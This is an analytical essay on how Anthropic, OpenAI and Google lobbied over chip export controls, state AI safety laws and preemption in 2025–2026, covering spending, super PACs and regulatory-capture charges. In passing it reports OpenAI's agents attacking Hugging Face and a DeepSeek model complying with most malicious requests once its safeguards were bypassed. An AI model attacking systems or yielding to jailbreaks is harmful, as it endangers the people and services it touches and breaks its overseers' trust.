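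Anthropic also wrote that Chinese companies named chip restrictions as their main constraint and needed two to four times as much power for similar results. Three months earlier, Amodei had written that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies. Both statements could be true if, as Amodei expected, the controls were only starting to affect the newest generation of computing clusters. But in that case, DeepSeek would be weak evidence that the controls had already worked.

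Much of the comment was about American industry. Anthropic feared that data centers for frontier training would move overseas, as the manufacture of solar panels and batteries had. It noted that the US share of world chip production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%. These are reasonable concerns for an American government, but they have little to do with catastrophic risk.

Anthropic repeated its March requests for a lower limit on license-free orders and more money for enforcement. But it also suggested letting Tier 2 countries with secure data centers buy more chips through agreements with Washington. It warned that Chinese companies were stockpiling chips before the May 15 deadline and that any delay would encourage more stockpiling.

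Nvidia objected to a different passage, in which Anthropic had written that smugglers hid processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed AI chips alongside live lobsters. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Nvidia called these "tall tales" and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied that national security was bigger than any one company's interest and that the smuggling was well documented.

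Both companies were partly right about the smuggling. TechSpot noted that photographs of the smugglers' hauls existed, but the woman with the false belly had been carrying ordinary Intel computer processors, not AI chips. The case showed that people smuggle electronics in strange ways, but it was poor evidence that China was getting the chips Anthropic worried about.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a more serious argument to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, saying that the rule would force Nvidia to retreat from the rest of the world as it already was from China, and that Huawei was stepping in. He was no more neutral than Anthropic, since Nvidia stood to lose sales.

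### The government changes its mind about China

The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule two weeks after Anthropic's comment. It kept the older controls on China and issued guidance the same day on chips used to train AI models and on how companies could spot smuggling, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). Over the next year and a half, officials repeatedly changed what China could buy or use.

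| Date | Decision | Closest to the position of |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needed a license to sell the H20 to China, in effect a ban | Anthropic |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule | Nvidia; Google and OpenAI had asked for changes |
| July 2025 | The administration let H20 sales resume | Nvidia |
| December 2025 | Trump approved sales of the stronger H200 | Nvidia |
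| November 2026 | Data centers abroad needed a license to serve large Chinese customers | Anthropic |

Nvidia, which doesn't compete with the three labs on frontier models, did better than any of them in 2025. Amodei had wanted an H20 ban since January and got one in April, but it lasted only three months. Anthropic objected to the reversal in its July response to the AI Action Plan.

### Altman's doubts

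At a dinner in San Francisco on August 14, 2025, Altman told reporters he was worried about China. When they asked whether it would be reassuring if fewer advanced chips reached the country, he answered, "My instinct is that doesn't work," according to Newsio (2025), which carried CNBC's report. He thought the government might control the wrong thing, and that people might build their own chip factories or find a way around the rules (OODA Loop). He also said China could probably outpace the US in building capacity to run models.

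Some reports made Altman's answer sound more settled than it was. *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China* (Buntz, 2025) quoted his instinct that export controls "don't work", with the words "export controls" added in brackets. Altman was guessing about one policy and did not ask the government to abandon it. Five months earlier, OpenAI's letter to the White House had suggested that the controls on China might be extended to more chips.

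Altman's doubts about controls also fit badly with his forecasts. Supporters of controls hope to gain time, because building advanced chip factories takes years. In January, Altman had told Bloomberg Businessweek that AGI would probably be developed during Trump's term. If that was right, holding China back for only three or four years would cover the period he thought mattered. He had also told the Federal Reserve conference in July that he worried most about an enemy getting superintelligence before the US. He could reasonably doubt that controls would prevent this, but he didn't offer the reporters a better way to prevent it.

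### OpenAI's data centers abroad

OpenAI's strategy was to spread American AI. On May 7, 2025, it launched OpenAI for Countries, a program to help friendly governments build data centers and use its products. At his Senate hearing the next day, Altman welcomed the end of the Diffusion Rule but accepted that some limits would be needed. On May 22, nine days after the administration formally dropped the rule, OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi called Stargate UAE, with Nvidia among its partners.

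The United Arab Emirates had been in Tier 2. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are counted, so a gigawatt could power about 700,000 of them, or fourteen times a Tier 2 country's ordinary allowance. Vetted American companies could build outside the country caps, so the rule did not forbid projects of this size outright. But the 7% limit on what they could put in any one Tier 2 country would have made the site much harder to build.

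OpenAI argued that if the US didn't supply these countries, China would. Anthropic had argued the opposite in April, saying that American chips were scarce and valuable enough that a country wanting large amounts of computing power should have to invest in the United States to get it. Which company was right depends mostly on whether Huawei could have filled the gap in time, and CSIS had thought in early 2025 that it couldn't in the short term. But the American government might still have lost influence over the Emirates by refusing, and the Gulf states had money and cheap energy that American developers wanted.

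### Google between two businesses

Export Compliance Daily (2025) listed Google, OpenAI and Microsoft among the Diffusion Rule's critics in April 2025. Google's complaint in March was about its cloud business, which a ban on Nvidia's sales to China would affect much less than the rule would. Google also designs its own AI chips (TPUs), which it uses for Gemini and rents out through its cloud.

The GAIN AI Act, a bill that Congress considered in autumn 2025, would have required chipmakers to meet American demand before selling advanced chips to countries under US arms embargoes, including China. Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft backed it and Nvidia opposed it, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China* reported that Google took no position.

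Google's silence is understandable, since the bill would have helped it as a buyer of Nvidia chips but might have restricted it if it ever sold its own. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argued that the bill would delay American chipmakers with paperwork and cut the foreign revenue that pays for their research. Congress left the bill out of that year's defense bill. Putting American buyers first is also a poor fit for a safety argument, because it doesn't address what those buyers do with the chips.

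### Stronger chips for China

In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the US government would take 25% of the revenue. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security carried this out with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously refused licenses for such chips by default, but would now decide case by case.

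The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing described it as the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, six times better than anything then available to China and nine times above the limit in the export controls. China did not plan to make an equally good chip for another two years.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". An article from Brookings defended it by arguing that AI progress seemed to have plateaued, so superintelligence was not close enough to justify cutting American companies off from the world's largest chip market. That premise failed in 2026, when the administration itself treated new American models as a threat to national security. The article also warned that controls might fail to stop China while still costing American suppliers sales, a concern that did not depend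 on a plateau.

Amodei was harsher than Sullivan. At Davos on January 20, 2026, he called the sales "crazy" and compared them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). The comparison is bad, because a chip can train a medical model as easily as a military one. Amodei himself had written a year earlier that he didn't want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine. But he took a risk by making the comparison, because two months before, Nvidia and Microsoft had said they planned to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026).

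In February he took the case to Congress. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, met him and then announced a bill with the Republican Jim Banks to ban sales of certain AI chips to China. The meeting doesn't prove that he persuaded her, since Banks was already sponsoring the GAIN AI Act.

### The claim that a lead makes AI safer

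Anthropic made its fullest argument about safety on May 14, 2026, in *2028*, a paper that described two possible futures. In one, the government tightened controls, and American models were 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. In the other, it did nothing, and Chinese developers were only a few months behind. Anthropic thought the American lead in May 2026 was at least several months.

The paper contained three separate safety arguments, of uneven quality.

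The best argument for restricting chip sales is that it would give defenders more time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argued that if China had built such a model first, its hackers would have known about the bugs before anyone could fix them. The same reasoning applies to terrorists and criminals, because Chinese developers often release open-weight models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Government testers at CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when they used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. A longer American lead would delay the point at which a badly protected model could help someone build a weapon.

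Anthropic also argued that a close race would push American and Chinese companies to release models sooner and discourage governments from regulating them. This is plausible, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also competing with each other for customers, and a weaker DeepSeek would not have ended that. At Davos, Amodei had been confident that he and Hassabis could work out the remaining race between them, but in May the companies had no such agreement.

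The weakest claim was that a large lead would make it easier to cooperate with China on safety. History gives some reason to doubt it. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries signed their first agreements to limit long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were much closer to equal. A weaker power may fear that a deal will freeze it in second place. On the other hand, the US can offer China access to chips in return for safety commitments only if it is withholding them.

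### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

The oldest objection to controls is that they push China to do without American technology. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in January 2025 that the US had put China "on high alert" that chips mattered and had given companies around the world a reason to avoid American parts. She called it an open question whether the controls had been wise, but thought it made no sense to reverse them because the harm was already done, according to Fortune (2025).

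Anthropic answered in the May 2026 paper that China had been spending heavily on its own chip industry since before the controls, through programs such as Made in China 2025. It cited an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also quoted an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that buying American chips would slow China's efforts to make its own.

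The numbers support Anthropic more firmly on the size of the gap than on its cause. Huawei's share can shrink while its output grows, if Nvidia grows faster, and nobody can observe how fast China would have built its chip industry without controls. The executive's remark is more useful because it undercuts the argument for selling China chips to keep it dependent. If China will build its own chips whatever the US does, selling it American ones in the meantime only gives it more computing power.

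The objection about the race is harder to answer. If racing makes AI harder to keep safe, as Hassabis had told Axios, then Anthropic's talk of a "commanding" lead adds to the problem by giving Chinese officials a reason to hurry. The company tried to limit this by writing that it hoped for peaceful relations and supported talks with Chinese experts. But it still preferred a future in which China couldn't compete outside a small group of autocracies, and a Chinese reader would probably notice that more than the support for talks.

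### Chips that China could rent

By 2026, Chinese companies could use the best chips without importing them. US law covered the sale of chips but not access to them over the internet, and the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on controlled chips in Southeast Asia. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) had described a gray market of small data centers in Asia and the Middle East that rented out servers without asking who the customers were. Amodei's January 2025 essay had concentrated on smuggling, but smuggling a million chips is harder than renting access to them from a Malaysian data center.

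In its May paper, Anthropic asked the government to close this route. On May 31, officials clarified that sellers needed a license to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, a requirement that dated from 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig. Chinese companies could still rent chips that other companies owned.

Anthropic became more isolated over chips that autumn. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic left ITI, a technology trade group, in September because the group opposed adding three chip-control bills to the annual defense bill. One of the bills would make companies track their chips to catch smugglers. Google, OpenAI and Nvidia were also members. Neither Google nor OpenAI left, though membership doesn't prove that they agreed with the group on this point.

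On November 16, the administration acted to require suppliers to get a license for any data center, anywhere in the world, that provided Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). That is only about 760 H100s, so the rule covers far more than training frontier models. Existing data centers above the limit had 90 days to get a license. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media were exempt.

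The rule also required licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on to China. US-headquartered companies were exempt from this requirement if the exporters reported the shipments. Google therefore faced a lighter version of the burden it had complained about in 2025, while Anthropic got much of what it had asked for in May. Neither company can clearly claim credit for the rule. The bureau that issued it said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, which one expert at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen before.

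The new rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public has until January 19, 2027, to comment, so the companies may still ask for changes.

### Are export controls a safety policy?

A company that calls for export controls is asking the government to slow down someone else. The controls didn't stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI is an American company and could legally buy as many chips as it was able to. Export controls reduce the risk that a hostile government or a poorly protected Chinese model causes a catastrophe, but they don't change the risk from Anthropic's own models.

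Export controls also placed some limits on Anthropic. The Diffusion Rule it defended would have restricted exports of its own model weights, although this mattered little to a company that sells access to its models and keeps the weights private. In June 2026, an export control order barred foreigners from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic switched them off for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Officials lifted the order on June 30, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Export law had stopped an American developer from selling a model, which no federal safety law could do, though Anthropic had not asked for the law to be used this way.

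Whether the export controls reduce the risk of losing control of AI depends on how American companies use their lead. The controls give them time for testing and slower releases, but if they use the lead to get further ahead, they may reach the dangerous systems sooner. In 2025 Anthropic asked for the lead without promising to use any of it to slow down, beyond the conditions already in its safety framework. The 14-day wait it promised in November 2026 was a small part of a lead it hoped would last one or two years.

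Amodei's own arguments on this also conflict. In January 2025 he hoped that AI systems building smarter AI would make the American lead last, and Anthropic still relied on that process to widen the lead in its May 2026 paper. By September he thought the same process was so dangerous that companies had to slow it down. He believed companies could do this together without losing their lead over China, and the export controls support that plan much better than the earlier one.

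OpenAI's and Google's positions on chip exports were no more consistent with their leaders' warnings. Altman feared that an enemy would get superintelligence first, but in 2025 he doubted the main policy for preventing it and wanted no rule that would slow OpenAI down. Hassabis objected to an international race on safety grounds, but Google did not use that argument against the Diffusion Rule in its March 2025 filing.

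## Do commercial interests explain the differences?

Commercial interests explain some of the differences. Someone who knew only how the three companies made money in 2025 could have guessed nearly everything Google asked for and most of OpenAI's requests, but would have expected Anthropic to support the moratorium on state AI laws, which it opposed. Anthropic's requests in 2026 were easier to explain by its commercial interests.

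### Lobbying

| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62 million | Up nearly 12% |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | Up more than 330% |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | Up about 70% |

The totals for Alphabet and OpenAI come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis of disclosure filings by the political reform group Issue One. Anthropic's comes from Bloomberg's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Alphabet spent more than two and a half times as much as the other two combined, but it also had far more to lobby about. In the last quarter of 2025 alone, it lobbied on at least a dozen federal bills about AI and children's online safety, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

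Anthropic's lobbying spending more than quadrupled in a year. Its public quarrel with the White House, which began in October 2025, can't explain this. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, Anthropic had raised its spending in every quarter since the end of 2023 except the quarter when the quarrel began, when it fell slightly. The growth then resumed. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

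These are small sums for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year by October 2025, and it spent less than 0.05% of that on lobbying. Nvidia spent $4.95 million, under a third of Alphabet's total, and got more of what it wanted on chips that year than any of the three labs. Many others were also lobbying on AI. *Generative Influence*, a report by Tanglis and O'Grady for the watchdog group Public Citizen, found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists were working on it. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) suggested that super PACs and donations to projects such as Trump's ballroom might achieve more than lobbying when the White House was setting most AI policy.

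### OpenAI's president and Anthropic pick sides

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, wants light regulation and a single national AI rulebook that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Its stated mission includes opposing policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

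According to NOTUS, the network said that it and its allied nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in the network's election filings. Part of the gap is probably nonprofit money, which such filings mostly leave out.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, was one of the main donors. In *The AI Factions*, a guide published by the Higher Ground Institute, Gage (2026) put the gifts from Brockman and his wife, Anna, at $25 million, more than eight times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2025. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each.

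The committee's list of its main 2025 donors included Brockman and the AI company Perplexity, but not OpenAI. OpenAI can therefore fairly point out that Brockman was giving his own money. But the distinction is small, because his network was trying to override state laws, as OpenAI had asked the White House to do.

Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Together, the two gifts were about thirteen times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in 2025. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed the group's aims: transparency from frontier developers, no preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards, export controls on chips, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. These aims were very close to Anthropic's own requests.

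Anthropic denied that the policies would benefit it as a developer, saying they would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". Transparency rules would do that, but export controls fall on chipmakers and Chinese competitors.

Anthropic (2026) wrote in July that it made both gifts on the condition that nobody use them to influence an election. But Public First also runs super PACs, one for each party, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the group as backing congressional candidates. The condition kept Anthropic's money out of the races, but a group with $40 million for its other work can spend more of its remaining money on them. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

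### What the money achieved

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City in June 2026. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge put the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a friendlier candidate.

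Six months after OpenAI welcomed the signed version of the RAISE Act, its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the biggest funders of a campaign against one of the people who wrote the law. Either Brockman and his company disagreed about state safety laws, or the company was only being polite about a law it could no longer stop.

The networks were much more cautious in the autumn. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future put most of its money into safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same tactic among cryptocurrency super PACs, which spread small sums among candidates who are going to win anyway and then advertise a high success rate.

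In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive general election races that Gage counted. The most expensive was a Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican whom her opponent called "Data Center Darline". The Democrats Public First backed won, and the Republicans it backed mostly lost. The winners included Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, who will take a California seat in the House.

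The midterm results are poor evidence that voters preferred one company's policy to the other's. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and both networks' candidates rose or fell largely with their parties. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cited a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but larger shares named government corruption and the cost of living. Much of the anger was also about local data centers. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) described opposition to them, and voters went against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, which were not about the risk of AI escaping human control.

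Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported. By Gage's count, groups that wanted stronger rules spent $44.4 million, more than the $27.9 million spent by the industry's side. Some of the $44.4 million came from groups hostile to AI companies, whose success Anthropic would not necessarily welcome.

### How each company made its money

OpenAI earned much of its revenue in 2025 from monthly ChatGPT subscriptions, and it also sold to businesses and software developers. Because members of the public, including teenagers, used its product directly, state laws on chatbots and children affected it early. It was also planning enormous data centers, some of them abroad, and needed investors to believe it would grow fast enough to pay for them.

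Anthropic sold mainly to other businesses. In October 2025, Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that its annual revenue rate had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. He also reported tens of thousands of start-up customers and a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War. By December, Anthropic was the fourth most valuable private company in the world, according to *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, a statement to the Senate by its head of national security (Chhabra, 2025). Business and government customers worry about reliability and leaks, so a reputation for caution helps Anthropic sell Claude.

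Google was already very profitable. It earned most of its money from advertising, much of it shown alongside search results, and it also rented computing power to cloud customers. AI improved both businesses, and Google designed its own chips to run it. A law that delayed new AI models would have hurt Google less than OpenAI or Anthropic. But Google had so many products that almost any state AI law would have affected at least one of them. It also owned a stake in Anthropic, so it would gain if its competitor did well.

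### What would pure self-interest predict?

If each company cared only about profit, all three would favor the moratorium, because having no law is cheaper than complying with one. Google would want the widest override of state laws and OpenAI the next widest, since they had the most products that those laws could cover. Anthropic, which sells to businesses and doesn't allow users under 18, would gain less but have no reason to object.

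Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would not fear a transparency rule much, since all three already published safety frameworks. They would resist liability, large fines and any ban on releasing a model. All three competed with Chinese developers and would be glad to see them run short of chips. Google and OpenAI would also want to build freely in friendly countries. Anthropic had no project like OpenAI's in Abu Dhabi to protect, so caps on chip sales to other countries would do it little harm.

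In the table, "either" marks a case that fits sincere concern about risk as well as it fits self-interest.

| Issue and company | What profit alone suggests | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption: Google | Seek the widest override | Asked for a broad one; lobbied for the moratorium | Hit |
| Preemption: OpenAI | Seek one that covers chatbot laws | Asked for a narrow one; Altman then favored the moratorium | Mostly a hit |
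| Preemption: Anthropic, 2025 | Support the moratorium or keep quiet | Opposed it | Miss |
| Preemption: Anthropic, 2026 | Escape stricter state laws | Drafted a bill that would override them | Hit |
| State bills: Google | Resist without drawing attention | Left the argument to trade groups | Hit |
| State bills: OpenAI, 2025 | Avoid new legal duties | Asked for an exemption | Hit |
| State bills: OpenAI, 2026 | Make rivals pay costs it already bears | Asked for rules on monitoring models | Either |
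| State bills: Anthropic | Accept cheap rules and avoid costly ones | Endorsed SB 53; did not back New York's tougher bill | Either |
| Chips: Google | Protect its cloud business | Objected to the Diffusion Rule's burden on it | Hit |
| Chips: OpenAI | Open friendly countries, restrict China | Asked for both; Altman later doubted the limits on China | Hit, then miss |
| Chips: Anthropic | Keep chips from Chinese competitors | Asked for tighter controls | Either |
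| Sales to Chinese-owned companies: Anthropic | Keep customers who pay | Turned them away | Miss |

The correct predictions deserve some suspicion, because anyone writing them at the end of 2026 already knows what the companies did, and it is easy to find a profit motive for a decision after the fact. The wrong ones are more informative, because a writer with hindsight should have avoided them.

Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium can be made to fit the commercial explanation, since its customers value safety and Amodei could have been advertising to them. But if fighting regulation and supporting it both count as commercial, no decision could be evidence against the explanation. A better test is whether the decision went against Anthropic's commercial interests. It put the company at odds with two of its own investors and with an administration whose goodwill it needed. If this was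 marketing, it was risky and badly aimed, because the customers it would have impressed did not decide whether Anthropic could sell its next model.

The ban on Chinese-owned customers is weaker evidence of sincerity than it appears. Amodei wrote that it meant "forgoing significant short-term revenue", but he gave no figure. Anthropic could hardly ask Congress to keep chips from China while selling Claude to firms that might serve the Chinese military. The ban did cost money, but it also gave Anthropic some credibility for its most valuable request on chips.

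Chinese models directly threatened OpenAI's prices, so a profit-seeking chief executive should have praised any policy that held them back. Altman did not, which is evidence against a commercial explanation. He may simply have given his real opinion over dinner.

### Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a firm or industry shapes rules to serve its own interest. Sacks added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

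He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of the technology. According to 404 Media, Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's worries. He did not ask for a particular law. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and thought Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas.

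The dates contradict Sacks's claim about the states. Hundreds of state AI bills were pending by March 2025, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only days before it passed.

The claim about start-ups is no stronger, because SB 53 largely exempts them. Sacks could have made a better case about state laws on ordinary AI products, but Anthropic wasn't behind those.

The accusation of fear-mongering is hard to test because it is about motive. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, summed it up as the claim that AI safety is "a mere commercial tactic", and thought this a convenient argument for people who wanted AI to move faster. Amodei could have been planning ahead when he gave similar warnings in 2023, but it is more likely that he believed them.

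Sacks also had a financial interest. Issue One reported that he and his investment firm, Craft Ventures, still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies that would benefit from a block on state regulation. He and Amodei were each asking for the policy that suited his holdings, but that does not make Sacks wrong about Anthropic or Amodei wrong about AI.

### Amodei's reply

In a statement a week later, on October 21, Amodei responded to the charge about start-ups. He said Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and had proposed an early version of it. He also said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us".

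That is a good answer, though it appeals to Anthropic's self-interest and is slightly too favorable to the company. Anthropic's own July framework suggested a much lower revenue cutoff than the law California passed, so it would have required more firms to comply.

Amodei spent much of the statement on how well Anthropic got on with the administration, citing its government contracts, his conversation with Trump at an energy summit, and the former Trump officials on its advisory council. He wrote that Anthropic had "respectfully disagreed with a single proposed amendment" in Trump's budget bill, the moratorium. He argued that the real danger to American leadership was filling Chinese data centers with American chips, but did not mention that the administration had let H20 sales resume in July.

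Five weeks after giving his 25% estimate, he replied to a man who had accused him of spreading fear. The reply did not mention biological weapons, loss of control or catastrophe, the fears that had provoked the quarrel. Instead of defending the warnings on their merits, he set out to show that Anthropic was a loyal and successful American company. As with the March filings, the content seems to have depended on the audience.

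### The charge returns in 2026

Sacks renewed the attack after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. He had left his White House post in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reported that Sacks told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. Sacks wrote that "the easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them to agree not to build it. He accused them of wanting an exception to antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and an approval process to replace product liability, which lets people sue over harm from defective products.

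This was a better argument than the one he had made in 2025. Competitors who agree to limit their output usually raise prices and keep newcomers out, and antitrust law exists to prevent this. A company that has passed the government's test can also defend itself in court by telling a jury that it did everything the experts wanted.

Sacks's alternative is weak against the largest dangers. A company can pay for harm only up to what it owns, and after a catastrophe there might be few people left to sue it. The advice that a company slow down on its own also doesn't address the companies' argument that a rival would take its place. But Sacks was right that each company could have slowed down somewhat without a new law. Anthropic, which went further than the others, promised a 14-day wait in November.

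Amodei's November proposal addressed the point about liability, but Sacks called that plan regulatory capture too, as AIAIAI.FYI noted. Noah (2026) also worried about this in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article in the left-leaning New Republic. He wrote that Trump was foolish to reject regulation, but that nobody should leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Can a self-serving rule be a good rule?

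In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported American laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. The Baptists objected to drinking, and the bootleggers wanted one day a week without competition. The bootleggers' motive did not affect how well the law reduced drinking, but it gave people a reason to check the details, because a bootlegger would be happy with a law that closed the stores and did nothing about illegal stills.

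Export controls are the clearest example. They benefit Anthropic by holding back its Chinese competitors, and they may also delay the day when a poorly protected model helps someone build a weapon. A lawmaker can accept the second effect as a reason for the controls without thinking well of the company that proposed them.

A transparency rule costs companies little, which weakens both sides' claims about SB 53. Anthropic's endorsement proved little about its willingness to make sacrifices. But the law also gave it hardly any advantage over its main American competitors, which published similar documents, so it would have been an ineffective way to hurt rivals. Anthropic's motives don't change the law's value to the public.

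Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 does worse on the same test. Its terms on evaluators and state laws benefited Anthropic without making a catastrophe less likely. Sacks would have been more likely to find regulatory capture in this draft than in SB 53.

He also used the word "capture" for only half of the problem. Investors who benefit from a lack of state regulation can capture policy by preventing rules, just as developers can by shaping rules to suit themselves. Leading the Future's donors were trying to prevent rules, and Issue One counted Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws among the technology industry's biggest wins of the year.

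### Was it the change of government?

Trump's return to office explains much of the change in tone. Axios contrasted OpenAI in early 2026 with its earlier position, when its chief executive came to Washington to support broad regulation. It wrote that the White House's desire for AI companies to succeed had largely drowned out talk of regulating them.

But all three companies faced the same administration and asked it for different things, so the administration can't account for the differences between them. OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, under Biden, so its resistance to state safety laws began before the election.

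The events of 2026 also count against the idea that the companies were following the government's mood. The companies began asking for compulsory rules while Trump was still president and Washington was still resisting such rules. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the administration's freeze on Anthropic's models better explain that change.

### Did the founders believe different things?

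Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI had been founded on claims that it would build the technology the right way, and that "we didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously". He described the years since as almost a side-by-side experiment between two approaches, and mentioned Anthropic's early investment in research on how to look inside AI models.

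This is a founder's account of his own company's origins, and OpenAI's leaders would tell it differently. But it fits the timing better than the commercial explanation does. The founders' disagreement came before ChatGPT and Claude, and before either company had much revenue to protect, so the products can't have caused it. The founders' beliefs may have come first and shaped the business, since people who worry about misuse may prefer to sell to companies they can vet rather than to everyone.

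Belief explains Anthropic's position on the moratorium, which commercial interest does not. It also explains why Amodei attacked the sale of H200 chips to China two months after Nvidia had said it would invest in his company. It explains much less well Anthropic's silence about state laws in March 2025, its coolness towards New York's bill and its weak draft in 2026. A founder who saw a one-in-four chance of things going very badly would probably have pushed harder in all three cases. Belief seems to have set the direction of Anthropic's lobbying, while commercial interest and caution limited how far it went.

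Leaders' beliefs also do not easily explain OpenAI's position. Altman had signed the same statement on extinction as Amodei but, unlike him, did not ask for anything like a transparency law. OpenAI's staff also disagreed among themselves. Brockman funded Leading the Future, while Gage listed OpenAI employees among the donors to a group allied with Public First.

### Who decides at Google?

Hassabis does not run Google's lobbying, so one would expect it to follow Google's whole business and hardly change when his views do. The 2025 record matches this. Google's requests concerned its cloud customers, its liability and a broad range of state laws.

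This explanation clears Hassabis of inconsistency, and it is compatible with the commercial one because it shows why commercial interests were so unchecked at Google. Lawyers and policy staff represent their employer's interests, so a scientist who fears a catastrophe has to persuade them or speak for himself. Amodei and Altman could overrule their lobbyists, though Amodei said he had not read his company's draft bill.
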